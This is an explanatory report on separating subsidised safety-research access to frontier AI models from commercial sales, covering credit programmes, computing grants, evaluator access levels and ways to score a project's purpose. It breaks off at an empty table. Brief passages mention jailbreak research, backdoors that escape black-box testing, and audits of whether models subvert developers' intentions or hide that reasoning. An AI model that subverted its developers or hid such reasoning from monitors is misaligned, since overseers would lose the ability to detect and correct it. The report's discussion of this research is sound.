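# Telling subsidised safety access to frontier AI apart from commercial sales

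## What subsidised safety access is and why it is separated from sales

Subsidised safety access is free or below-market access to AI models, computing time or software tools for people who use them to study or reduce risks from AI. Governments, charitable donors and the companies that develop the models all provide it. These companies also offer discounts and free credit to win customers, and the two practices can look identical from the outside.

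The technology alone does not show whether a researcher bought access to an AI model or received it as a subsidy. Two researchers can send prompts to the same Claude model through the same interface when one bought access from Anthropic, the model's developer, and the other got $1,000 of it free because she studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Under the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants get the standard models that anyone can buy and must follow the same usage policy as paying customers. Anthropic reviews applications once a month and tells applicants who cannot wait that they are welcome to buy credits in the meantime. The same person could therefore be a customer in March and a recipient in April while running one experiment on one account.

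### What changes hands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. API credits are prepaid units that pay for those requests. Computing time, by contrast, means hours on specialised chips, which researchers need to train or alter a model, or to run one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) they have downloaded.

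Safety research covers a fairly wide range of work. OpenAI, which runs a credit programme much like Anthropic's, invites proposals on what objective a model is really pursuing, how it works internally, how it handles strange or hostile inputs, and how someone could misuse it. Its list also includes fairness and the effects of AI on society, so the boundaries of the field are unclear even for a single developer.

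Much of this work is expensive. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers and interviewed outside researchers. They found that cost kept some people out, because evaluators often have to submit prompts repeatedly, automatically and systematically, and may need a commercial API with higher usage limits to do it. The usual argument for a subsidy is that a university group with a good test and no budget cannot run it.

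### Who gives, and what they want

Governments usually want the same budget to serve several aims. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, compares publicly supported computing facilities with vouchers that users spend at commercial providers, as in India's IndiaAI mission. It lists AI safety research among the aims of such support, along with helping the domestic AI industry, strengthening national sovereignty and shaping markets. Britain's AI Research Resource is a single programme with mixed aims. According to the OECD's policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), it provides computing capacity to public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized firms, and the government has committed £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030.

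Donors, mostly foundations, typically want research that would not have happened without their money. They often own no models or chips, so they have to buy the access they give away. If a foundation pays a developer's normal price for credits and gives them to a researcher for free, the foundation has subsidised the researcher, but the developer has made a commercial sale.

Developers have the most mixed motives. A company that funds outside study of its models may learn about faults before they hurt anyone, and it also gains users, goodwill and evidence to show a regulator. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The credits pay for Tinker, the company's own service for adapting models, and the company had recently released two open-weight models itself.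 The grants can still be sincere, but the same money benefits both the research and the business, as is normal when a developer funds such work.

### The three questions

Three questions sort these transactions:

1. What is the access for? The answer concerns the work that the recipient will do with it, and whether that work studies or reduces risks from AI.
2. Through whom does it pass? The route from funder to recipient is the channel, and it includes who pays, who supplies and who selects.
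3. How far below the benchmark price is it? The benchmark price is what a comparable commercial buyer would pay, which is often less than the list price that the supplier publishes.

Access counts as subsidised safety access only if it has a safety purpose and is priced below the benchmark. An ordinary commercial sale is supply on terms that the seller offers comparable customers for business reasons, including routine discounts. The channel shows who bore the cost and who had power over the choice of recipient, and it largely determines which rules apply. Purpose, price or channel alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

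Subsidised safety access and a free trial can have similar terms, but they differ in what the recipient has to be doing to qualify. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*, Anthropic gave each approved startup $1,000 in API credits, the same sum it gives a safety researcher. The startup's credits expired after six months, and a free year of team accounts went only to companies that were new to that product. Anthropic's *Claude Startups* adds that the credits work only on Anthropic's own API and not through other cloud platforms. The offer is openly meant to win customers, but the terms alone don't show this, because OpenAI's research credits also expire, after twelve months, and work only on OpenAI's models.

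A zero price does not show that access is safety access, even when every recipient is a scientist. Anthropic gives free API credits for scientific projects, with a focus on biology (Anthropic, 2026), and in *Expanding support for scientists* it announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers for one year. These programmes may well be worthwhile, but a project that uses a model to study proteins is not studying the model's risks.

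Suppose a government safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, buys a large block of credits at the price any other customer of its size would pay. The purchase is clearly for safety work, but it includes no subsidy, so it belongs in the government's spending on safety rather than in a list of the developer's contributions. A developer that listed it there would be counting its own revenue as charity. Access can still be a benefit at full price. Anthropic lets users request certain retired models that are no longer on general sale and charges the standard rate for them. A researcher who needs to repeat an old experiment benefits from being able to buy access at all, and a calculation based only on price will miss that benefit.

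The third case is a discounted sale through a public body. A ministry's purchasing agency negotiates 30% off the list price of a chatbot and passes the discount on to civil servants who draft letters with it. This is not subsidised safety access, because drafting letters is not safety work. There is also no subsidy if a bank buying the same volume would have got the same discount. The sale could be mistaken for assistance in the accounts because the price is low and a public body arranged it.

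Real programmes with public channels are harder to classify. BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources* describes an arrangement in which Google gives AI models and cloud credits to as many as 200 European researchers, with the European Commission independently managing their selection. The access is free and the selection is public, but the aim is to support science in general. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which the US National Science Foundation distributes computing power and model access to American researchers, received donations both for safety research and for other research. Harrington and Vermeulen record that OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in API credits for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research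 on model safety. An auditor who classified all three donations by their shared channel would therefore get at least one wrong.

### A working scheme, not an official test

No government or international body appears to have defined safety access to AI. The nearest official text is probably the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts developed the voluntary Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable models on the market and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. The commitment does not cover models that count as similarly safe to, or safer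 than, a reference model.

That promise settles two of the three questions for the cases it covers, since the price is zero and the purpose is to monitor serious risks after release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also defines "independent external" evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. But it has no glossary entry for safety access as a category or for how much access is "adequate". It also leaves out most of this subject, such as a foundation's grant of computing time or a public voucher.

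The OECD has defined a related idea, "AI openness". According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the term means the broad public availability of, and ease of access to, things like model weights, data, safety tools and computing resources. The definition does not depend on who pays or why, so a safety tool on sale to everybody and one given to a single laboratory could both qualify.

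The three questions are therefore a working scheme, adapted from the rules on foreign aid and public subsidies. Aid statisticians look at the purpose of a payment, whether it comes from an official source, and whether its terms are concessional, meaning better than the recipient could get on the market. Subsidy authorities check whether public resources were used and whether the recipient gained an advantage that the market would not have given. Neither set of rules was written for API credits, and the fit is loose in places. Two careful auditors could apply the scheme to the same contract and disagree, but they could identify which of the three questions they had answered differently.

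### What depends on the answer

The most immediate consequence is for spending totals. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in "subsidized Daybreak access". Daybreak is its programme of AI models and tools for vetted cybersecurity defenders, and the company aimed to have recipients use the credits within six months. The sum is 800 times OpenAI's gift of safety research credits to the American research resource. Including it in a table of safety support would dwarf every other entry, but excluding it would omit what may be real help to water utilities and electric grid operators facing attackers who also use AI. Neither choice is obviously right, which is a good reason to state the purpose beside the number. A company that pledges credits also sets the price at which they count, and they may cost it much less than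 the same amount in cash.

*Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a report on paying for AI capacity in poorer countries, counts official aid, development-bank finance and earmarked philanthropic or corporate pledges separately from commercial capital spending on AI infrastructure. This is useful because it keeps data-centre investment from being counted as aid. Ordinary discounts can still be counted as aid, however, since a corporate pledge can consist largely of price cuts that a good customer would have got anyway.

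Even an honest pledge measures what a giver has allocated, and the recipient may never use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including the OpenAI and Anthropic research credits. Seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda, a chemist, also tracked her own award of a workspace with 25 seats. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting it she had received an automated ticket but no decision, although the supplier could already count the workspace as awarded. This is one case, and most of the ten programmes serve science in general, but credits for safety research pass through the same institutions.

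Subsidy law applies when public resources give a business an advantage it could not have bought on the same terms. A university group that tests models on Britain's public computers and publishes everything is unlikely to raise a subsidy problem, but a small firm that uses the same free computing time to build a product for sale might. Calling the product a safety tool would not by itself remove the problem. A developer that gives away its own capacity at its own expense usually falls outside these rules, so an official who mistakes a public subsidy for a private gift may skip a legal check the arrangement needs.

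Credits can harm competition without breaching subsidy law. The OECD argues that the expected gains from AI depend largely on markets that stay open to new entrants and let users switch at low cost. Credits that work with only one supplier make markets less open, at least a little. A laboratory that receives them writes its software around that supplier's models, trains its students on them, and has to pay to switch when the credits run out. A rival with a better product but less cash cannot easily match the offer. Safety credits have this effect as much as startup credits do, so labelling them clearly does not remove it. A clear label does stop a company from presenting an ordinary sales campaign as public service, and it lets a public body that passes on such credits see that it may be helping to choose a market's winner.

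Harrington and Vermeulen describe developers as gatekeepers of their access programmes who can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Anthropic's terms would allow this. The company supports topics it considers high priority, reserves the right to reject an application for any reason, and does not explain individual refusals. These terms are not evidence that Anthropic has ever rejected an inconvenient project, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

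Free access to a model does not in itself taint a finding. The European code pairs free access with a requirement of financial independence, so its drafters evidently considered the two compatible. A $1,000 credit matters little to a funded laboratory, but the pressure is more serious for a group that could not work at all without the next award. Paying does not protect a researcher from the supplier's displeasure either. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a group that tested whether Midjourney's image generator would produce material that might infringe copyright. The researchers were using paid commercial accounts, and the company closed several of them without a refund.

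## Choosing what to provide: credits, model access, computing time or tools

The experiment largely determines which kind of support is useful. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect needs to send it many questions, and API credits pay for that. If she wants to know whether further training can remove a model's safeguards, she has to change its weights, which she cannot do by prompting. If she is looking for internal signs that a model is about to give a false answer, she needs its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Ordinary commercial services for closed models do not show them.

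Programmes do not always choose what to provide based on what the experiment needs. Six of the ten that Lavinda examined hand out credits, probably because credits are easy to issue.

### Cash

Cash is the most flexible form of support because the recipient can buy credits from several developers and compare their models, rent chips, or pay an assistant to check results by hand. The sums vary widely. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives its participants small grants for rented chips or API credits and covers only costs it has confirmed in writing. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on one call for technical research, and it welcomed requests for credits alone.

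A cash grant costs the donor its full face value, so it is easy to record, but it buys only what is on sale. A foundation with $5 million cannot buy a researcher the weights of a closed model or a month's access to an unreleased one unless the developer agrees.

Some donors therefore combine several forms. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, offers two tiers of awards, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The foundation also provides computing resources, help from software engineers and API credits. According to the copy of the call on Granted AI, applicants can ask for either money to buy computing or time on the foundation's own machines. This choice is useful because a group that already rents chips would probably prefer the money, while a group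 with no engineers may do better on machines that someone else maintains.

### API credits

Credits suit studies that send prompts to a model, collect its replies and count how often something happens, without examining the model's internals. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. If the dialect study asks each of 5,000 questions ten times, with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out per request, the 50,000 requests cost $700 on Opus 5.5 and $1,400 on Fable 5.2. Anthropic halves both figures for customers who can wait for their answers and send requests in batches.

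Testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, uses up credits much faster. If an agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 in one attempt, that attempt costs $10 on Opus 5.5 before any discount for text the model has already processed. A $1,000 award then covers 100 attempts, or 20 tasks tried five times each.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program normally awards a standard amount of API credit. Anthropic approves larger sums only rarely, and it receives thousands of applications for each monthly review. The credits pay for API use but not for the Claude chat application. A research programme with many members applies once and shares the credits from a single account. Researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude cannot take part.

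The programme excludes unreleased and experimental models, which Anthropic reserves for very few partners who test them before launch. The credits also do not pay for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples to change its weights. Anthropic's page mentions a preview of fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service, but the programme does not cover it.

Anthropic's usage policy matters most to researchers who attack models on purpose. Anyone studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, has to send the kind of request that Anthropic's enforcement team looks for. Recipients of credits are not exempt, and the team acts when an account's violations pass a threshold. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, but this is awkward for anyone whose work depends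 on independence from the company. Jailbreak specialists can also apply to a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

An exemption of this kind and Anthropic's offer of retired models at the standard price both give special access without a subsidy. The researcher credits are a subsidy only, since they lower the price of models that anyone can buy. Repeating an old experiment on a retired model may require both the developer's permission and somebody's money, and a funder who wants this done should record them as separate contributions.

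OpenAI gives up to $1,000 in credits, the same amount Anthropic normally awards, and recipients can use them on any of its publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, while Anthropic reviews them twelve times. OpenAI's credits expire after twelve months, whereas Anthropic's page gives no expiry date. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or to belong to a nonprofit that does research. Researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them, and anyone who needs more has to apply again. OpenAI also limits how fast an account can send requests, so recipients may have to ask for a higher limit before running a large test. They must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and can appeal if they think OpenAI suspended their account by mistake.

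When credits are awarded quarterly, a model may be withdrawn before they arrive. A researcher who applies in October waits for the December review and then about four to six weeks for the credits. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal on 11 December 2026, so credits for a study of that version would arrive too late. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. A giver can avoid some of these problems by asking which version the project needs before setting the award date.

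OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning from its public service. Organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and on 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers. A first-time recipient of its research credits can therefore study how the models respond but cannot fine-tune them. An older guide that recommends credits for fine-tuning research is out of date on this point.

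### Computing time

With enough computing time, researchers can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it or remove parts of it, or train a small model from scratch, without a developer's enforcement team blocking the experiment. However, computing time doesn't give them access to closed models, and results from an open model may not carry over to closed ones.

Credits for Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, are a hybrid form of support, because the recipient gets credits but uses them for training. Thinking Machines Lab suggests experiments that show why access to training matters. One tests whether a model that refuses to help with an attack lacks the knowledge or has it and suppresses it. Researchers fine-tune the model on harmful examples and measure how quickly the ability appears. If a small amount of training is enough, the model probably already had the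 ability. Another experiment trains a model in defensive cybersecurity and measures how much the training also helps attackers.

The maximum Tinker award is $50,000, fifty times Anthropic's normal award or OpenAI's maximum, but the application is short. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* requires a one-page summary, the contributors' CVs and some administrative details, and the company promises to review applications within one week of the deadline. According to its announcement *Tinker*, the company also gives university classes $250 in Tinker credits per student, so safety researchers and students receive the same product.

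Training and research staff can cost more than access. Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month placement in safety research, provides each fellow with about $15,000 of computing a month and close mentoring from Anthropic researchers. Anthropic told applicants for the 2026 cohorts that fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, so working with a developer's staff does not necessarily bring access to its internal systems.

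Computing time alone is of little use to a group that cannot operate the machines. Someone has to load the model, split it across chips and restart the job when it fails. Britain's public AI computers and similar facilities can provide this time, but a small safety group may spend a good part of it learning to use the system.

Some computing centres remove this burden by running open models themselves and letting researchers send prompts. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes such a service for users of the American national laboratories. NHR@FAU (2026), a computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, reports that its service handled two billion tokens in one day. That volume would cost $200 to $800 at the market price it quotes for one open model ($0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens),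 and $10,000 to $30,000 at the price it quotes for OpenAI's high-end models. The lower range is the better guide to what users received, because they were using open models. The centre does not log the content of requests, so it cannot tell how much of the use was for safety work, or for research at all.

Providers also withdraw hosted models. The *Inference Service Overview* from Jetstream, an American research cloud, records the removal of DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout on 6 October. Losing access to these models is less serious than losing a closed model, because a researcher with enough chips can still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

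### Pre-release and deeper access

Some questions concern an unreleased model, or a version of it without its usual safeguards, and only the developer can provide these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of AI companies, finds that outside testing before launch is largely at the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks ahead. Its examples of deeper access include tests by American and British government bodies and by the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research.

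*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for such arrangements. Dangerous capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The paper separates what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells her about it, and how long she has.

Access to the model itself can be divided into three levels by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access also gives her a partial view of the internals and lets her fine-tune the model on her own data. White-box access gives her all the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in each internal number would change the result. She can also write her own loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

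The depth of model access affects what an evaluator can detect. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts on average. An evaluator with black-box access who collects 10,000 replies still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next token. She can use these to calculate the chance of that exact reply without having to generate it, but she needs to know its wording first.

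The authors combine depth, information and time into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company tells her | Time | When the authors think it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, including versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch filters off | The instructions given to the model, broad facts about training data, how the safeguards work, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
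| AL2 | Fine-tune on her own data, control how the model picks tokens, see log-probabilities | Detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See and change activations, see gradients, use her own loss function | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

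Ordinary research credits do not provide even AL1 access, because the recipient gets the released model with its filters on. Charnock and colleagues warn that such safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that request limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. Credits are still useful for studying the product the public uses, but they are a poor substitute for testing before launch.

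Developers have not always met AL1's time requirement of 20 business days either. That figure comes from the European Code of Practice, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that failed.

The paper mainly recommends that companies choose a level of access that matches the model's risk. The level can differ between kinds of access, and a company that cannot spare much time could partly make up for it with deeper access or more information. The paper adds that such swaps have limits. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may escape black-box testing even if the evaluator has the full training dataset.

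They also argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because the evaluator can work through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers, and because confidentiality agreements and other familiar safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk. This seems plausible for a few trusted testers. However, one precedent they cite is OpenAI's offer of fine-tuning on customers' own data, which the company has since begun to close. OpenAI could still provide fine-tuning privately, but outside testers can no longer count on a public service built for paying customers. AL3 is more speculative, since the authors knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

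Deeper access takes the developer's staff time, may delay a launch, and carries security risks that credits do not. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a dishonest one could use a version without refusals to plan a real attack. The staff time, delay and risk have no published price, and the access levels do not depend on who pays. A company could charge for AL2 or give AL1 away, so an auditor needs to record the level and the subsidy separately.

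The authors match their three levels to three standards in the European code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it closely. The match is their own interpretation, based on public information, and they acknowledge that companies may give testers more access than they disclose. A contract should therefore list the exact permissions as well as name a level.

### Shared facilities and research tools

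A shared facility can give many researchers white-box access at once if the models are open. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this in the United States. A team at Northeastern University develops it, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computing. The US National Science Foundation supported it with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

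NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts the service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users cannot observe or alter the internal computation. NDIF users can examine and change every step. They write an experiment in NNsight, a free software package, specifying which part of the model to read or modify. The software turns these instructions into an "intervention graph", which separates the design of the experiment from the running of the model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus, Todd and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2025). NDIF then runs the graph on a model it has already loaded.

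Access to a model's activations is useful for finding internal signs of a false answer. A researcher runs the model on statements she knows are true or false, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. She can then alter the activations and see whether the answers change. If they don't, the pattern she found may be a by-product that doesn't affect what the model writes.

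Sharing a loaded model makes such work much cheaper. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* includes among its examples a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Under an ordinary computing grant, each group would load its own copy. On NDIF, many people use the same loaded copy, and a job may last only a fraction of a second.

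Access to NDIF's publicly funded machines is free for educational and research users who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Researchers elsewhere can still install NNsight and run it on their own hardware. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models. Both are well behind the frontier, and NDIF cannot provide access to a closed model's internals. NDIF is good for developing a method, but researchers need a company's help to find out whether the method works on its newest system.

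Suppliers can also provide tools without computing time. Fellows at Anthropic released software that traces some of the steps a model takes towards an answer and lets researchers change internal features to test their explanation. Giving away another copy costs almost nothing, although someone has to pay for the original work and the upkeep. A tool that runs on the supplier's servers is less dependable, because the supplier can shut it down. OpenAI plans to close its Evals platform for testing models on 30 November 2026. Customers can move their tests to other software, but a funder who had paid for a year of work on the platform would now have to pay for the move as well.

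The table matches common needs to these forms of support. The dollar figures for prompting and agent tests are based on the assumptions above and Anthropic's list prices, and a real project's costs may be several times higher or lower.

| Research need | Suitable form | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send 50,000 short prompts to a public model | API credits or cash | $350 to $1,400, depending on model and batching |
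| Test an agent on long tasks | A larger credit award or cash | About $10 per attempt, so $1,000 for 100 |
| Repeat a study on a retired Claude model | Anthropic's permission, plus cash | Standard API price |
| Fine-tune an open model | Computing time, or credits for a training service | Depends on model size; Thinking Machines Lab gives up to $50,000 |
| Read or change an open model's activations | A shared facility such as NDIF | Free to eligible users; the public award behind NDIF was $9 million |
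| Test an unreleased model with its filters off | Access agreement at AL1 | No published price; developer's staff time over at least 20 business days |
| Fine-tune a closed model before release | Access agreement at AL2 | As for AL1, plus stronger security |
| Read a closed model's activations | Access agreement at AL3 | Unknown; no outside trial known in January 2026 |

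## Deciding whether the purpose is safety

The same API credits can pay for a safety study or a shopping assistant, so a funder or auditor has to judge the purpose from documents. Applicants write most of these documents.

### Four checks on a proposal

1. Read the stated purpose in the document on which the funder based the award.
2. Check that the work plan serves that purpose.
3. Ask whether the funder would have paid for the work without the safety aim.
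4. See who may use the results.

A useful statement of purpose names a risk and what the project will do about it. "We will measure whether models behave differently when they detect a test" is specific enough to compare with a plan, but "we are committed to safe AI" is too vague for that. The agreement and the proposal it is based on are better evidence of purpose than a press release, because they state what the recipient has promised to do.

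The work plan shows how the team would use its access. If a team asks for 10,000 chip-hours to study deception but plans to use 9,000 of them to train a better general model, the safety study is probably a small part of the project. Some training may still be necessary, since nobody can study a behaviour in a model that lacks it. The reviewer should ask what each large block of computing is for before deciding that it doesn't serve the safety study.

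To test the funder's motive, the reviewer asks whether the funder would still have supported the proposal without its safety aim. Useful evidence includes the budget the money came from, the selection panel's criteria, and any version of the proposal the applicant sent to investors. This test is separate from additionality, which concerns whether the work would have happened without the support. If a rich laboratory gets free credits for an alignment study it would have run anyway, the purpose is still safety, even though the support has added nothing.

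Results reduce risk only if they reach somebody who can act on them. Publication usually achieves this, but it may be better to send a working method for removing a model's safeguards privately to the developer and a government safety institute. If only one company is allowed to use the results and it plans to build them into a product, the reviewer has some reason to doubt the stated aim.

### The OECD's markers

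Aid statisticians already ask whether a funder would have paid without a particular aim. Officials who report aid spending can follow the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook with a three-value score for whether a project pursues an environmental goal, such as limiting climate change:

- Principal (2): the goal is fundamental to the project's design or motivation, and the funder would not have paid for the project without it.
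- Significant (1): the documents state the goal, and the designers shaped the project partly to serve it, but they had other main reasons for undertaking it.
- Not targeted (0): a reviewer examined the project and found that it does not pursue the goal in any significant way.

A blank means nobody has assessed the project, so an auditor should not read it as zero. The OECD's other markers cover subjects such as gender equality, nutrition and disaster risk, but not AI safety, so applying the scores to AI access is an analogy with no official standing.

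Officials score the intention that the documents state in advance, whatever the outcome. In one of the OECD's examples, a project to help a health system cope with diseases that climate change is making more common can receive the marker for climate adaptation, but a project to treat the same diseases cannot if climate change played no part in its design, even though the clinics might do identical work. This makes scores easier to compare but favours applicants who know which words to use, so the work plan needs to be checked separately. For climate adaptation, the OECD recommends that the documents describe the risk, state an intention to address it, and show a direct link between the risk and the project's activities. A funder could ask the same of safety proposals.

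A project can have several principal goals, so a commercial aim does not rule out the top score. A promise to limit the harm that the project itself might cause does not earn a score above zero, and neither does obeying the law or following common-sense business practice. The scores do not measure money, so a $10 million project with a significant safety aim does not count as $10 million of safety spending.

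### Three proposals

Suppose three applicants ask a public funder for free computing time. One, a university group, wants to train small models to pursue a hidden goal and test whether auditors can discover it. The group will publish its methods, most of the chip-hours go into the models it needs for the test, and the funder has no other reason to pay. This alignment study scores "principal". It would lose that score if the group planned to use most of the computing time to improve the models' general reasoning.

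A company wants to build a tool that attacks customer-service chatbots with hostile inputs and reports their weaknesses, and it plans to sell the tool to banks. If the company is building the tool because banks want it, and the plan covers only faults that cost banks money, the tool is "not targeted". If the company has added tests of whether chatbots help with serious crimes, and will share those tests with outside evaluators, "significant" is reasonable. The tool could even be "principal" if the funder is paying because of a serious risk that no customer would pay to reduce. The planned sale matters when the funder calculates the subsidy, but it does not determine whether the purpose is safety.

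Suppose a start-up wants to train a general coding model and promises that the model will refuse to write malware. The refusals limit harm from the start-up's own product, so the project is "not targeted". If the start-up also plans to measure how often coding models insert hidden flaws and to publish the results, the funder could mark the whole project "significant". But it would learn more by funding the measurement separately and marking that award "principal".

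OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives 100,000 academics free access, would also be "not targeted" as a whole. According to R&D World, it focuses on model access, training and support for scientific work.

### OpenAI's purpose clause and what followed it

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to try unreleased models, including o3-mini. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) contained a short purpose clause that allowed recipients to use the access "only for safety research purposes". Recipients could not share their access. OpenAI could withdraw it without notice, and could read their prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms.

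The clause did not define safety research, so much depended on how OpenAI chose the applicants. OpenAI's call for applications, *Early access for safety testing*, suggested building evaluations of dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause significant harm. VentureBeat reported that the application form asked about the applicant's research focus, past work and plans for the model. Those answers would have let OpenAI compare the stated purpose with the intended work, at least roughly.

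Other terms protected OpenAI's business. Recipients could not distil its models, which means training another model to imitate them, or train any model on the outputs. The second ban keeps competitors from getting cheap training data, but it would also rule out some safety research, such as training a small monitor on o3-mini's replies.

Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI still had the terms on its website in June 2026, and it does not appear to have named a successor. Several other arrangements now serve some of the same purposes. The ordinary researcher credits work only on public models. OpenAI also announced a safety fellowship in April 2026, which gives fellows a stipend, mentoring and credits but no access to internal systems. Outside assessors test unreleased models under individual contracts.

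OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from these contracts. Assessors may use their work for research, publication and teaching if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. These conditions restrict use of the results, whereas the 2024 clause restricted use of the model. OpenAI also offers every assessor compensation, in money, credits or both, and refers to the assessor as the "Supplier" in the contract. An assessor who accepts payment is selling OpenAI a service and needs the model to perform it, so recording that access as a gift would be odd.

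OpenAI's newest agreements, signed on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, tie access to particular questions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will get some of the internal material OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training). Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

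A purpose this specific is easy to check against a work plan, but it also lets the developer influence what the assessor studies. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. In one of its two assessments, METR has more freedom to choose what to investigate. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

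Goodfire's work is harder to score. Its researchers will examine models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, but that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Correcting a fault during training may prevent harm and may also give OpenAI a better product to sell.

### Why safety and capability work overlap

Many improvements serve both safety and commercial aims. A model that follows instructions more accurately is less likely to delete the wrong files, and customers will pay more for it. A more capable model may cause fewer accidents but give more help to criminals. Even a test of dangerous abilities can require capability work, because the tester has to get the model's best performance before concluding that it cannot do something.

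Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far common safety benchmarks, or standard tests, simply track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then gave them PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. Each model's capability score was its row of the table multiplied by those weights:

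capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. For each safety benchmark, the researchers arranged the results so that a higher score meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation to compare how the models ranked on safety and on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

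| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
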